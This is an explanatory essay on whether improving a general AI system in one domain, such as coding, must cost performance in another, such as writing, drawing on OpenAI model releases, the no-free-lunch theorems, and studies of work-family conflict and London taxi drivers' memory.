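# Trade-offs between capabilities in general AI systems: why improving in one domain can cost performance in another

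## What it means for one skill to cost another

A general AI system is a single model that people use for many kinds of work, such as writing code, drafting letters, solving equations and translating. All of these skills share one set of internal numbers and one training budget, so work that improves the model in one domain (a group of related tasks, such as mathematics or creative writing) may make it worse in another. Some of these losses may be fixed limits. Others disappear with a larger model, more data or better training, and it is often hard to tell from outside which kind a given loss is.

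Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has admitted that GPT-5.2's writing suffered while the company focused on other skills. OpenAI released the model for ChatGPT in December 2025. At a town hall for developers in January 2026, Altman was asked about users who found its prose "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. "I think we just screwed that up," he answered, according to Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*. OpenAI had decided to put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and he still thought it had good reason to. But he said the company had "limited bandwidth", and "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another."

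The technical effort improved performance, at least by OpenAI's own figures. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval, a test of knowledge work across 44 occupations, up from 38.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 for ChatGPT Users a Week After Declaring 'Code Red'* (2025). OpenAI also claimed that the faster "Instant" version was better at technical writing and translation. A reviewer, Mehul Gupta, thought translation had become worse and the tone flatter. Wilkins reported Gupta's view in *Sam Altman Says Oops, They Accidentally Made the New Version of ChatGPT* and asked whether proficiency in one domain would now start to weaken performance in the others.

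Improving one skill can hold back another in two ways. The other skill can decline, so that the new model writes worse than the old one did. It can also improve, but by less than it would have if the developer had spent its effort differently. Users seldom notice this second effect because they can't compare the model with the one the developer would otherwise have built. In either case, the developer may have lacked the staff, time or computing power to work on writing, or the model itself may have been unable to hold both skills at full strength, however much work went in.

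Altman's explanation was about the developer. If he was right, OpenAI should have been able to restore the model's writing ability later without losing the gains in coding.

### What training does to a model

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training requires a measure of how wrong the model is, called the loss. This is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, 0.25 gives about 1.39, and 1 gives zero.

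The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry states how fast, and in which direction, the loss would change if that parameter went up a little. The training program computes the gradient on a batch of text and then moves every parameter a small step the other way:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the step size. A toy model might have a single parameter and a loss of (θ − 3)². At θ = 1, the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4. A step size of 0.1 moves θ to 1.4, and the loss drops to 2.56. After enough steps, θ settles close to 3. A real training run does the same for billions of parameters at once, over an enormous number of batches. The rule lowers the loss on whatever is in the batch, and it has no term that protects skills the batch doesn't exercise.

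Developers apply this procedure in stages. Pre-training comes first and is the most expensive. In this stage, the model learns to predict a large, varied collection of text. Every's *Vibe Check* (2026), a review of the later model GPT-5.5, describes it as the run that gives the base model its underlying patterns. Post-training comes next and includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, the model continues training on a smaller set of worked examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task repeatedly, something scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable.

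Reinforcement learning suits coding particularly well because a computer can run the code and check the result. A computer can't check a poem this way, so a developer who wants better writing has to pay people to judge drafts or train a second model to imitate their judgments. This may be part of why writing gets lower priority when developers have limited bandwidth, though Altman didn't give it as a reason.

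A benchmark, such as GDPval, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When researchers say that a capability improved or declined, they normally mean that scores on tests of that kind of task rose or fell. Writing quality is also hard to measure this way. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model, OpenAI conceded that problems with tone and conversational flow don't always show up in benchmarks. A team that relies on benchmark scores could let its model's writing get worse for months without seeing the scores change.

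### Did the writing come back?

Mostly yes, going by what OpenAI and reviewers have reported since, but the evidence is soft.

OpenAI released the GPT-5.3 Instant update on 3 March 2026 and called it "a stronger writing partner". The company published two short poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day, one by GPT-5.2 Instant and one by the new model, and argued that the new model's poem drew its emotion from observed detail while the older model's relied on sentiment. This is a single pair of poems, chosen by OpenAI. OpenAI also compared the new model with GPT-5.2, whereas the users at the town hall had been comparing GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.5.

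GPT-5.5 followed in April. Reviewers at Every listed "Better code, but worse prose" among the usual trade-offs of leading models, and were surprised by how few of these trade-offs GPT-5.5 had. They rated its writing above that of any OpenAI model since GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which leaves open whether it matched those two. It was also the strongest model they had tried on their own coding test, in which a model must rewrite a messy codebase as a senior engineer would. Its best run scored 62.5, compared with the low 30s for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the high 80s and low 90s for human senior engineers. One staff writer who had not used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year moved her work to GPT-5.5, though she still complained of over-smoothed transitions.

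Coding and writing both seem to have improved after GPT-5.2, which counts against the idea that OpenAI had reached a hard limit in December 2025. However, GPT-5.5 came from a new pre-training run, whereas the earlier GPT-5 models, up to GPT-5.4, all shared one, by Every's account. Its better prose might therefore reflect the new base model and tell us little about how well the old one could have written if OpenAI had given writing more attention. GPT-5.3 Instant is more useful evidence on this point. If it used the same base model as GPT-5.2, as Every's account implies, then post-training alone recovered at least some of the writing quality, though the claim that its writing improved comes from OpenAI itself.

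The later evidence is less clear. The opening of *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for its next flagship, claims the lead in computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work, but doesn't mention writing. OpenAI described the prose of GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed on 17 November, as "more direct and specific, with fewer generic takeaways and less filler", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported that early testers ran into confusing responses and unproductive loops despite the impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements.

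Later that month OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6, and some users were upset. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* quotes one who thought it "the last great writing model" and another who found GPT-6 "horrendous with its over-summarizations". These are anecdotes, and people tend to miss the model they are used to. The article mentions a similar backlash when OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Still, it is a little odd that people ended the year missing a GPT-5 model's prose, since Altman had begun the year by apologising for the prose of another GPT-5 model.

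### The Pareto frontier

Economists use the Pareto frontier to distinguish a real trade-off from waste. Applied to AI, the frontier is the set of systems, for a given budget, in which no capability can improve without another getting worse.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort to divide between coding and writing, and each skill's score is the square root of the units it receives. The square root gives diminishing returns. The first unit raises a score from 0 to 1, while raising it from 9 to 10 takes 19 units. Here are some models the developer could end up with.

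| Units on coding | Units on writing | Units wasted | Coding score | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 16 | 75 | 3 | 4 |
| 36 | 64 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| 49 | 51 | 0 | 7 | 7.1 |
| 81 | 19 | 0 | 9 | 4.4 |
| 49 | 25 | 26 | 7 | 5 |

The model at (3, 4) uses only a quarter of the budget. Its developer can double both scores by moving to (6, 8), and anyone who saw only that step would conclude that coding and writing improve together. But (6, 8) uses the whole budget. Raising coding to 7 takes 13 more units, which have to come from writing, so writing drops to 7.1. The frontier is the set of points that use the whole budget, which form the curve x² + y² = 100, with x for coding and y for writing.

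Users don't notice the loss when a model goes from (3, 4) to (9, 4.4), because writing still improves slightly. But the same budget could have raised writing to 8 while doubling coding to 6. When a model goes from (6, 8) to (7, 5), most of the fall in writing is unnecessary. With coding at 7, the developer could have kept writing at 7.1, but wasted 26 units of the budget. A gain in one skill alongside a fall in another therefore doesn't prove that the model was on the frontier.

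Altman's two remarks fit different rows of this table. "Screwed that up" suggests a mistake that left writing worse than it needed to be, even given everything OpenAI did for coding. "Limited bandwidth" suggests that OpenAI used all the capacity it had, mostly on something else. Both could be partly true.

The frontier also depends on the budget. If the developer has 200 units instead of 100, the model at (6, 8) can move to about (8.5, 11.3), gaining on both skills again. So "coding costs writing" is incomplete without saying what is held fixed, whether that is the developer's hours, the computing power, the amount of data or the number of parameters. A limit belongs to the model rather than the developer if it remains when the developer is willing to spend more on the same model.

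The example is too simple because it assumes that training on coding affects writing only by using up the shared budget. Real models keep both skills in the same parameters, so practice in one can help the other (positive transfer) or damage it (interference). A real model can lose performance because its parameters have limited room, a fixed amount of training data is divided among skills, skills trained together produce conflicting updates, later training on new skills causes the loss of old ones, or different skills call for opposite behaviour.

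### What a fair test needs

Comparing two commercial releases reveals little about whether training a model to code made its writing worse. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2 differ in ways that OpenAI has reasons not to disclose, and any of these could explain the difference in their prose. A proper experiment starts with copies of one model and changes only the training each copy gets. Otherwise, a difference in writing may have existed before the coding training.

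The copies also need to use the same amount of compute (calculation), or at least amounts whose difference is known. This applies when the model answers as well as when it trains, because many current models do better when they spend longer reasoning. Companies often don't control for this carefully when they launch products. OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra 5.5 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work called Agents' Last Exam. But IBTimes UK noted that the models ran at differently named reasoning settings, and that Astra's score covered all 122 tasks while Fable's covered 113. Such differences may be acceptable when comparing products, but they would make it hard to tell whether improving one skill had weakened another.

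A single-task control is a copy of the model that trains on one skill alone, and it is easy to pick the wrong one. Say the developer in the example trains a model on both skills, with 36 units on coding and 64 on writing. A copy that gets 100 units of writing and no coding will score 10 on writing, while a copy that gets 64 units of writing and nothing else will score 8. The 2-point gap is the writing performance lost by splitting the budget. To find out whether coding *harms* writing, the right comparison is between the mixed model and the 64-unit copy, since both get the same amount of writing training. If the mixed model scores 7.5, the half-point loss is negative transfer, which means the model does one task worse because it also trained on the other. If it scores 8.5, training on coding improved its writing.

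Finally, the difference has to be larger than the measurement error. The GPT-5.3 Instant update, which OpenAI praised for its prose, scored 54.1% on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, down from 55.4% before the update. Gizchina's *Beyond Benchmarks* called the decline negligible, but whether it was depends on the size of the test. With 1,000 right-or-wrong questions and scores around 55%, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 1.3. With 20,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.5, and chance would be an unlikely explanation for the same gap. HealthBench's true error will differ from these figures because it awards partial credit and both models answer the same questions. Training the same model twice with different random starting conditions also produces slightly different scores, so a careful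 experimenter repeats the runs.

The number of tests also matters, because people who check a new model on fifty benchmarks should expect a few scores to drop by chance. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports some trade-offs in the safety results for the same update, although on average the update caught prohibited content better than the older GPT-5.1 Instant.

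OpenAI could run the experiment on GPT-5.2 by starting with three copies of the pre-trained model. The first would get the post-training that GPT-5.2 actually received, the second would get the same post-training plus substantial training on prose, and the third would get only the prose training. Readers who don't know which copy wrote which draft would judge the writing. If the second copy writes as well as the third and codes as well as the first, Altman's explanation holds up. If the second copy scores lower on coding than the first by more than the measurement error, despite having had the same coding training, then the two skills interfered with each other inside the model.

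## The no-free-lunch argument against being good at everything

Some writers think that intelligence works in such a way that every gain in one skill requires a loss in another. If that were true, we would know without an experiment that GPT-5.2's gains came with losses. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, bases his argument on engineering. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, bases his on evolution and a mathematical result called the no-free-lunch theorem, while a group that includes Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argues from finite resources. The theorem is correct, but it concerns an average over every possible problem, and almost none of those problems resemble anything people want an AI to do.

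### Kelly and the center fielder

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published in The Technium in 2017, Kelly argued that intelligence has many dimensions, so minds can't sensibly be ranked on a single scale. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, though its mind is weaker than ours in other respects. Kelly expected AI to develop into a similar variety of minds with different strengths. He thought engineers could build a general-purpose mind that did many things passably, but that specialised minds would outperform it at each task. "You cannot optimize every dimension," he wrote. "You can only have tradeoffs." He concluded that no single AI would do everything better than humans.

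That conclusion doesn't follow, because specialists could beat a general AI at every task while the general AI still beat every human. Computer scientist Edward Felten made a similar point in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing center field takes several separate skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power, and every major-league center fielder is far better than Felten at all of them. An AI could likewise be better than a person in every dimension of intelligence, however many there are. In the earlier table of coding and writing scores, Felten would be the model at (3, 4) and the center fielder the one at (6, 8).

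A commenter on Felten's post objected that we know which skills center field requires and can measure them, but we understand intelligence much less well. That's fair, but it only makes it harder to tell whether an AI has overtaken us.

Felten showed that an AI could be better than people at everything, but not that anyone can build one. Kelly asked what evidence there was that the limit of intelligence lies above human level, but he offered none that it lies at or near human level. His comparison with physical machines is more interesting. After two centuries of industry, some machines can outrun people and others can lift more or cut more precisely, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. However, the main reason cranes can't run is that nobody needs them to. Developers do want one model that can both write and code, and they can add a skill to it without adding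 new hardware.

### What Wolpert and Macready proved

Kelly's maxim is a rule of thumb, but Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar-sounding result in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They studied search algorithms, which examine one point after another to find one with a good value. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, each point is a route and its value is the route's length. They showed that all search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible problems.

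A problem here is a function f that gives each point a value. The points and the possible values are finite in number, so the number of possible problems is finite too. An algorithm a is a rule for choosing the next point on the basis of the points and values it has already seen. After m looks, it has a list of values, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂, and any list d,

Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ_f P(d | f, m, a₂)

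The sum is over all possible problems. For algorithms that involve no chance, it equals the number of problems that produce the list d, which is the same for both algorithms. Any score that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for both.

The sum counts every problem once, so a problem people face daily gets no more weight than one nobody has ever met. The theorem also counts only evaluations of new points, not the time the algorithm takes to choose them.

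Suppose there are three points, A, B and C, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the aim is to find a 1. There are eight possible functions, from 000 to 111, where 011 means that A is 0 and B and C are 1. A searcher who starts at A finds a 1 immediately in four of them (100, 101, 110 and 111). If A is 0, the remaining candidates are 000, 001, 010 and 011. B is 1 in two of these, and so is C, so the second look adds two successes whichever point the searcher picks, for a total of six. The third look adds one more, bringing the total to seven, and the remaining function, 000, has no 1 to find.

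Starting at B or C gives the same counts of four, six and seven. Rules for choosing the next point don't help, because whatever the searcher has seen so far, half of the functions that are still possible have a 0 at any given unseen point and half have a 1.

Hill climbing is a search method that keeps moving to a better neighbouring point. The no-free-lunch theorem has the odd consequence that, averaged over all possible problems, hill climbing finds high values no faster than random search or a method that keeps moving to a worse point.

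Language models learn from examples, so a related theorem about learning is more relevant to them. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes Wolpert's 1996 version, in which every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen items right on average across all possible ways of sorting items into two classes. In the three-point example, a learner who knows that A and B are both 0 has to guess C, because the functions 000 and 001 fit the evidence equally well.

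Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes two scientists with the same set of learning methods. One tests the methods on held-out data and uses the most accurate, as researchers normally do. The other runs the same tests and uses the least accurate. Averaged over all possible problems, with each weighted equally, they do equally well. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to come up with problems on which the second scientist does better, and hard to imagine anyone working that way. He uses the equal-weight average to show how much every method depends on assumptions about the world, and doesn't believe that real problems are distributed that way.

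### When some problems are likelier than others

Now suppose that values seldom fall from left to right, so the order of search matters. The four functions in which they never fall (000, 001, 011 and 111) have a probability of 0.2 each, and the other four have 0.05 each.

| Looks | Chance of having found a 1, all functions equally likely, any order | Falls are rare, order A, B, C | Falls are rare, order C, B, A |
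|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35% | 65% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |

A search that starts at C is nearly twice as likely to succeed on the first look. If rises were rare instead of falls, a search that starts at A would have the same advantage.

Unequal probabilities don't always make one search order better than another, though. Suppose the three functions with a single 1 have a probability of 0.3 each, and the other five have 0.02 each. The chance of finding a 1 on the first look is 36% at every point, and all orders again perform equally well, because shuffling the points leaves the probabilities unchanged.

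Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, state that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that if a function is in the set, so is every rearrangement of its values. Few sets meet this condition. The eight functions in the example form 255 non-empty sets, and only 15 of them are closed. With ten points instead of three, 2,048 of the 2¹⁰²⁴ sets are closed, counting the empty set. Igel and Toussaint think the kinds of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to form closed sets. For example, shuffling the pixels of a photograph almost never produces another plausible photograph.

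Real data also has far more structure than most of what the theorem averages over. Kolmogorov complexity measures the structure in a string of bits by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Of all the strings of a given length, at most a fraction 2^(1−k) have a program at least k bits shorter than the string. For k = 21, that is about one in a million. An ordinary zip program can shorten a page of English by thousands of bits, so English text is extremely rare among possible strings. Nearly everything in the theorem's equal-weight average is noise. According to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, the problems people care about share a good deal of structure, and neural networks have biases that suit that structure. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption of no structure "absurd when applied to any real world situations".

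It is less clear how much a general method gains from this structure. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) proves that some algorithms beat others when simpler functions get more weight and the number of points is large enough, but the advantage may be small.

Wolpert and Macready also warned that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular algorithm. The searcher who starts at C does well because values seldom fall, and would do badly if they seldom rose. Someone who knows only that the world has *some* pattern has no reason to choose either end. A defense of a general AI therefore has to show that the system suits the kind of order the world has, and the obvious evidence is how well it does on real tasks.

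Wolpert would add that past success proves nothing about new problems without an assumption linking the two, a point close to David Hume's problem of induction. But this applies to specialists too, so it doesn't support the claim that specialists will outperform generalists.

### Hoel's principle

Hoel accepts that the theorem covers all possibilities regardless of how likely they are, and he doesn't base his argument on it. His essay, first published in July 2017 and now in The Intrinsic Perspective, proposes a looser "No Free Lunch principle" for evolution, intelligence, learning and engineering. He argues that adapting a brain or a neural network to some problems, whether through evolution or training, always makes it worse at others.

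Hoel's main analogy is a "superorganism" that is fitter in every environment than whatever lives there now. It would have to tolerate more heat than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, be hardier than a tardigrade, and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such a creature, even though we can define it, and Hoel thinks a superintelligence is impossible for the same reason. In his view, no single brain or network could do all of the following: play perfect Go, tell a funny story, bluff at poker and factor enormous numbers.

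The word "perfect" makes the claim easier to defend than it should be, because a system could be imperfect at all these tasks and still do each of them better than any person. As a reader commented under the essay, humans are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems despite the no-free-lunch theorems. The drawback of a large human brain is mainly that it needs more food and energy, and there's no obvious list of mental tasks that lizards do better in exchange.

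The same reader suggested that humans may be far short of the Pareto frontier. Speed also has an absolute limit, the speed of light, yet many machines move far faster than people without coming close to it. The suggestion seems logically sound, and Hoel's principle doesn't rule it out, but neither the reader nor Hoel had an estimate of how far away the frontier is.

The point at which an AI system would have to trade one skill for another may lie well above human level, partly because many human limits come from biology. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and Hoel, lists several of these limits. Brains use a lot of energy and have to get rid of heat, a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve cells are already close to the size at which random misfiring would start to disrupt them. An AI in a data centre is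 constrained by the cost of electricity and chips, but birth doesn't limit its size. Human biological limits are therefore weak evidence of where an artificial system would have to start making trade-offs.

The post also notes that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which isn't what one would expect if getting better at one made you worse at another. This is weaker evidence against a trade-off than it looks, because some people may have more of whatever all these tasks draw on, just as a developer with 200 units of effort can beat one with 100 at both coding and writing. Each person could still face a trade-off that comparisons between people don't reveal.

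Software may also be able to avoid some trade-offs by switching between settings. If a good memory gets in the way of creativity, an AI might be able to turn its memory down for a creative task and restore it afterward, which a person can't do. But the AI has to store every setting it switches between, so this helps less when two skills are competing for the same parameters.

Some of Hoel's evidence is now outdated. He cited research by Julian Togelius, who tested AI programs on a range of computer games and found that none did well on all of them. He also pointed out that it was hard to get a network trained on one task to do well on another. After seeing what AI systems could do, Hoel conceded in a later note to the essay that individual systems now do very well across many tasks without the switching between modules that he had described. He now expects to see human-equivalent "general"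 AI in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

### Finite energy and infinite tasks

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, make the most recent version of the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to stop pursuing artificial general intelligence, often defined as AI that can do everything a human can, and to build systems that learn useful new tasks quickly. They argue that humans aren't general either. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but ordinary computers now play much better, which suggests to them that humans as a species are bad at chess.

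The paper's argument from resources considers a system that divides a fixed amount of energy E equally among n tasks, which leaves E/n for each. As n grows without limit, E/n approaches zero, so a system that concentrates on a finite set of tasks will do better on them. The paper presents this as another way to frame the no-free-lunch theorem, but it's a separate argument, because the algorithms in Wolpert and Macready's theorem perform equally when averaged over all possible problems, even if they have unlimited energy and memory.

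The argument works against a system that has to master infinitely many unrelated tasks, which nobody is trying to build. The tasks people want done are finite, and they overlap. Suppose a developer has 100 units of effort for ten tasks that all require the ability to read English. If work on one task never helped with another, each task would get 10 units. If the developer instead spends 50 units on reading and 5 on each task separately, every task benefits from 55. A specialist system given all 100 units for one task may still do that task better, but its advantage is much smaller than it would be if the general system had only E/n units per task.

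Goldfeder and colleagues agree that tasks with a shared underlying structure can produce positive transfer, but add that tasks that compete for model capacity or require conflicting updates can produce negative transfer. It takes experiments to determine which happens with a given pair of tasks.

Their leading example of specialisation is AlphaFold, which made dramatic gains by concentrating on one scientific task, predicting the shapes of proteins. They expect that an AI asked to "fold proteins *and* fold laundry" wouldn't match a specialist at proteins. They may well be right, but AlphaFold's success doesn't show it, because the example doesn't compare AlphaFold with a general system that had the same resources.

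The argument also has an exception for a general system that develops specialised parts internally, for instance by routing each query to a different subset of its parameters. This makes the prediction hard to test, because if a general system did match the protein specialist, defenders of the argument could say that it had specialised internally. Even if they were right, a person who wanted one system for both jobs would have it.

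They also point out that planning becomes intractable in the worst case, so there is no reason to expect competence in arbitrary environments to take little computation. Such limits are real, and a reader of the blog reply to Kelly and Hoel mentioned a simpler one, that sorting N items takes on the order of N log N operations. But a program that only sorts faces this limit too, so generality doesn't cause it.

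In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly disputed LeCun's claim that humans aren't general. He thought LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which means acting intelligently in every computable environment. Hassabis argued that a brain is general in a weaker sense because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data.

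Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people have limited memory, time and attention, so a brain can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This would be true even if a brain could in principle compute anything, which they consider far from obvious. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they wrote. Kelly had made much the same point in 2017, noting that no real computer has infinite memory or time.

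The argument about the number of possible problems is clearly correct. A function that gives a yes or no for every combination of 40 yes-or-no inputs needs a table of about 1.1 trillion bits, or 137 gigabytes. Nearly all such functions have no description much shorter than the table, and nobody could memorise one. But nobody needs to, since the tasks people care about have much shorter descriptions. Hassabis can therefore be right that brains are very flexible, even though his critics are right that most possible functions are out of reach. Neither position settles whether a model that gets better at coding must get worse at writing.

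### Where the price falls

In the three-point example, suppose the function 001 stands for coding and 011 for writing. A searcher who checks the points in the order A, B, C needs three looks to find a 1 in coding and two in writing. Changing the order to C, B, A reduces both to one. The searcher has improved in both domains, but the theorem still holds because the new order is slower on other functions. The function 100 now takes three looks instead of one, and 110 takes two instead of one, so the total over these four functions is seven looks both before and after the change. If nobody needs 100 or 110, the slower searches on them don't matter in practice.

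But suppose writing is 100 instead of 011. Then the same change of order improves coding from three looks to one and worsens writing from one to three. The theorem holds in both cases. It guarantees a loss somewhere among all possible problems, but whether writing gets worse depends on what coding and writing are like, and finding that out requires training models and measuring them.

The theorem also doesn't depend on model size, so adding parameters can't remove the limit it sets. If a larger model regains the writing ability a smaller one lost, without losing any coding ability, the smaller model's loss must have had some other cause.

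## The comparison with a person's career and relationships

Someone who starts working longer hours may get a promotion, but she has less time for her family and friends, and those relationships may suffer. By analogy, an AI system that gets better at one task should get worse at others. This argument assumes only that a mind or a machine has limited resources, and doesn't depend on a theorem about all possible problems.

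In *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, Del Giudice and Crespi (2018) claim more generally that, in both brains and machines, "improving a system on one front will typically worsen it in other ways". "Typically" allows for exceptions, and the pairing of coding and writing could be one.

The analogy could fail if long hours damage relationships less than it requires, or if the damage happens for a reason that doesn't apply to a machine.

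### Work and family

Psychologists have studied conflict between work and family for decades, mostly with questionnaires. They distinguish work that interferes with family, as when a late meeting makes a parent miss dinner, from family that interferes with work. People who work longer hours report more interference with their families, according to QIC-WD's *Work-Family Conflict* (2022), a research summary from an American centre on workforce development. In couples where both partners have jobs, men report more of this interference than women, since men tend to work longer hours. *A cross-national meta-analytic examination of predictors and outcomes associated with work–family conflict* pooled 332 studies from 58 countries and found that heavy demands at work or at home reliably predict conflict between the two, but that the link between conflict and dissatisfaction was weaker in more collectivist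 cultures.

The size of the harm depends on the outcome. *A meta-analysis of work-family conflict and various outcomes* (2011) combined 427 effect sizes and found that work-family conflict was consistently linked to problems at work, problems at home and other, more general problems. QIC-WD's *Work-Family Conflict* rates the strength of some of these links. People whose work interferes more with their families report much more stress, moderately more burnout and moderately lower job satisfaction. In psychology, "moderate" commonly means a correlation of about 0.3, so one measure accounts for roughly 9% of the variation in the other. The summary reports no significant link with job performance. This fits the analogy slightly less well, because the analogy assumes that the person gains something at work in return, though interference with family isn't the same as hours worked.

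A rival line of research studies how work and family can benefit each other. In *When work and family are allies*, Greenhaus and Powell (2006) call it enrichment when experiences at work improve someone's family life, or the reverse, and they propose two paths. On the instrumental path, something a person gains in one role is directly useful in the other, as when a manager handles a difficult client with patience she learned from raising her toddler. On the affective path, a good day at work puts her in a better mood at home.

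Far fewer studies cover enrichment than conflict, but *Work–Life Balance* reports that their effect sizes are comparable. QIC-WD's *Work-Family Enrichment* reports that people are more likely to experience enrichment when they are more involved in their families. The same job can cause both enrichment and conflict, for example by teaching someone patience while taking up her evenings. Powell and Greenhaus (2006), in *Is the opposite of positive negative?*, complained that researchers had discussed the relationship between the two without fully clarifying it.

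The human case is more mixed than the analogy suggests, and enrichment looks a lot like positive transfer. But most of this evidence compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen to one person who took on more work. For example, some people may stay late at the office because they are unhappy at home.

### Lost time and lost skill

A week has 168 hours. Someone who sleeps for 56 of them and works for 40 has 72 left. If she starts working 60 hours, she has 52 left, which is 28% less time for everything else. But she is still as capable of being a good friend. If she goes back to 40 hours, she gets those 20 hours back at once, though her friendships may take longer to recover.

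Work-family research mostly concerns this kind of loss. For example, one questionnaire item that QIC-WD quotes, "My personal life takes up time that I'd like to spend at work", measures a shortage of time, not whether practice at one skill has damaged another. Such damage is the more troubling possibility for AI because a bigger budget might not fix it.

To find that kind of damage in people, researchers need to take someone who has learned an enormous amount in one domain and test their abilities in others.

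### London taxi drivers

Licensed London taxi drivers fit the description well. To qualify, they memorise the layout of about 25,000 streets within six miles of Charing Cross station, along with thousands of places of interest. Drivers call this "the Knowledge", and learning it usually takes three to four years.

In *London taxi drivers and bus drivers* (2006), the neuroscientist Eleanor Maguire and her colleagues Woollett and Spiers compared London taxi drivers with bus drivers, who had similar driving experience and stress but followed fixed routes. The taxi drivers were worse at taking in new visual and spatial information.

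In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire then gave a much longer set of tests to 20 taxi drivers and 20 other men of similar age, schooling and IQ. The drivers did better on three of the 22 memory measures, worse on five, and about the same on the other 14.

| Test | Taxi drivers | Other men |
|---|---|---|
| Judging which of two London landmarks is closer to a third (out of 10) | 8.90 | 7.70 |
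| Recognising London landmarks (out of 48) | 41.10 | 37.60 |
| Redrawing a complex figure from memory after 30 minutes (out of 36) | 19.72 | 24.85 |
| Rounds of study needed to learn where 16 objects go on a board | 4.00 | 2.95 |
| Objects put back correctly after 30 minutes (out of 16) | 9.40 | 10.85 |
| Recalling word pairs immediately (scaled score) | 10.85 | 12.80 |
| Recalling word pairs after 30 minutes (scaled score) | 10.75 | 12.10 |

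The drivers seem to have had trouble linking one new thing to another, such as an object to its place. They recalled short stories and recognised faces as well as the other men did, and their working memory was just as good.

With 22 measures and the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant difference, but Woollett and Maguire found eight. Only two of the eight pass a much stricter threshold of 5% divided by 22. One is a gain, the drivers' better judgment of distances between landmarks, and the other is a loss, the extra rounds they needed to learn the objects.

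But the taxi drivers might have had this weakness before they trained, if men who are bad at remembering where objects go on a board are more likely to take up the job. *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes* (Woollett and Maguire, 2011) checked this by testing 79 trainees at the start of their training, along with 31 men who weren't training. The trainees who later qualified, those who later failed and the other men all had similar memory scores at that point.

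Three to four years later, Woollett and Maguire tested 39 men who had qualified, 20 who hadn't, and all 31 in the comparison group. The new drivers were now better than the comparison group at judging distances between landmarks and worse at redrawing a complex figure from memory after half an hour. This is much better evidence that learning the streets caused the loss. The men who had failed to qualify were also better at judging the distances, but they weren't significantly worse at redrawing the figure. They may not have had the loss, or a group of 20 may have been too small to detect it.

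The loss looks less settled because the two studies found it on different drawings. Psychologists have two standard drawings for this test, the Rey figure and the Taylor figure. In 2009, the drivers did significantly worse on the Rey figure but not on the Taylor figure, and Woollett and Maguire suggested this was because people can remember the Taylor figure partly in words. In 2011, the new drivers did worse on the Taylor figure. Woollett and Maguire treat this as the same pattern, and it may be, but their earlier explanation doesn't fit it very well.

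Trainees who qualified had studied for about 35 hours a week over 39 months, or roughly 5,800 hours. Those who didn't had studied for about 17 hours a week, or roughly 2,600 hours in total. When Woollett and Maguire asked why people had stopped, trainees cited the time commitment, money and family obligations. Very few blamed the demands on their memory, though Woollett and Maguire suspect that some were hiding memory problems. If the trainees were telling the truth, conflict between work and family ended far more of these careers than any limit of the brain did.

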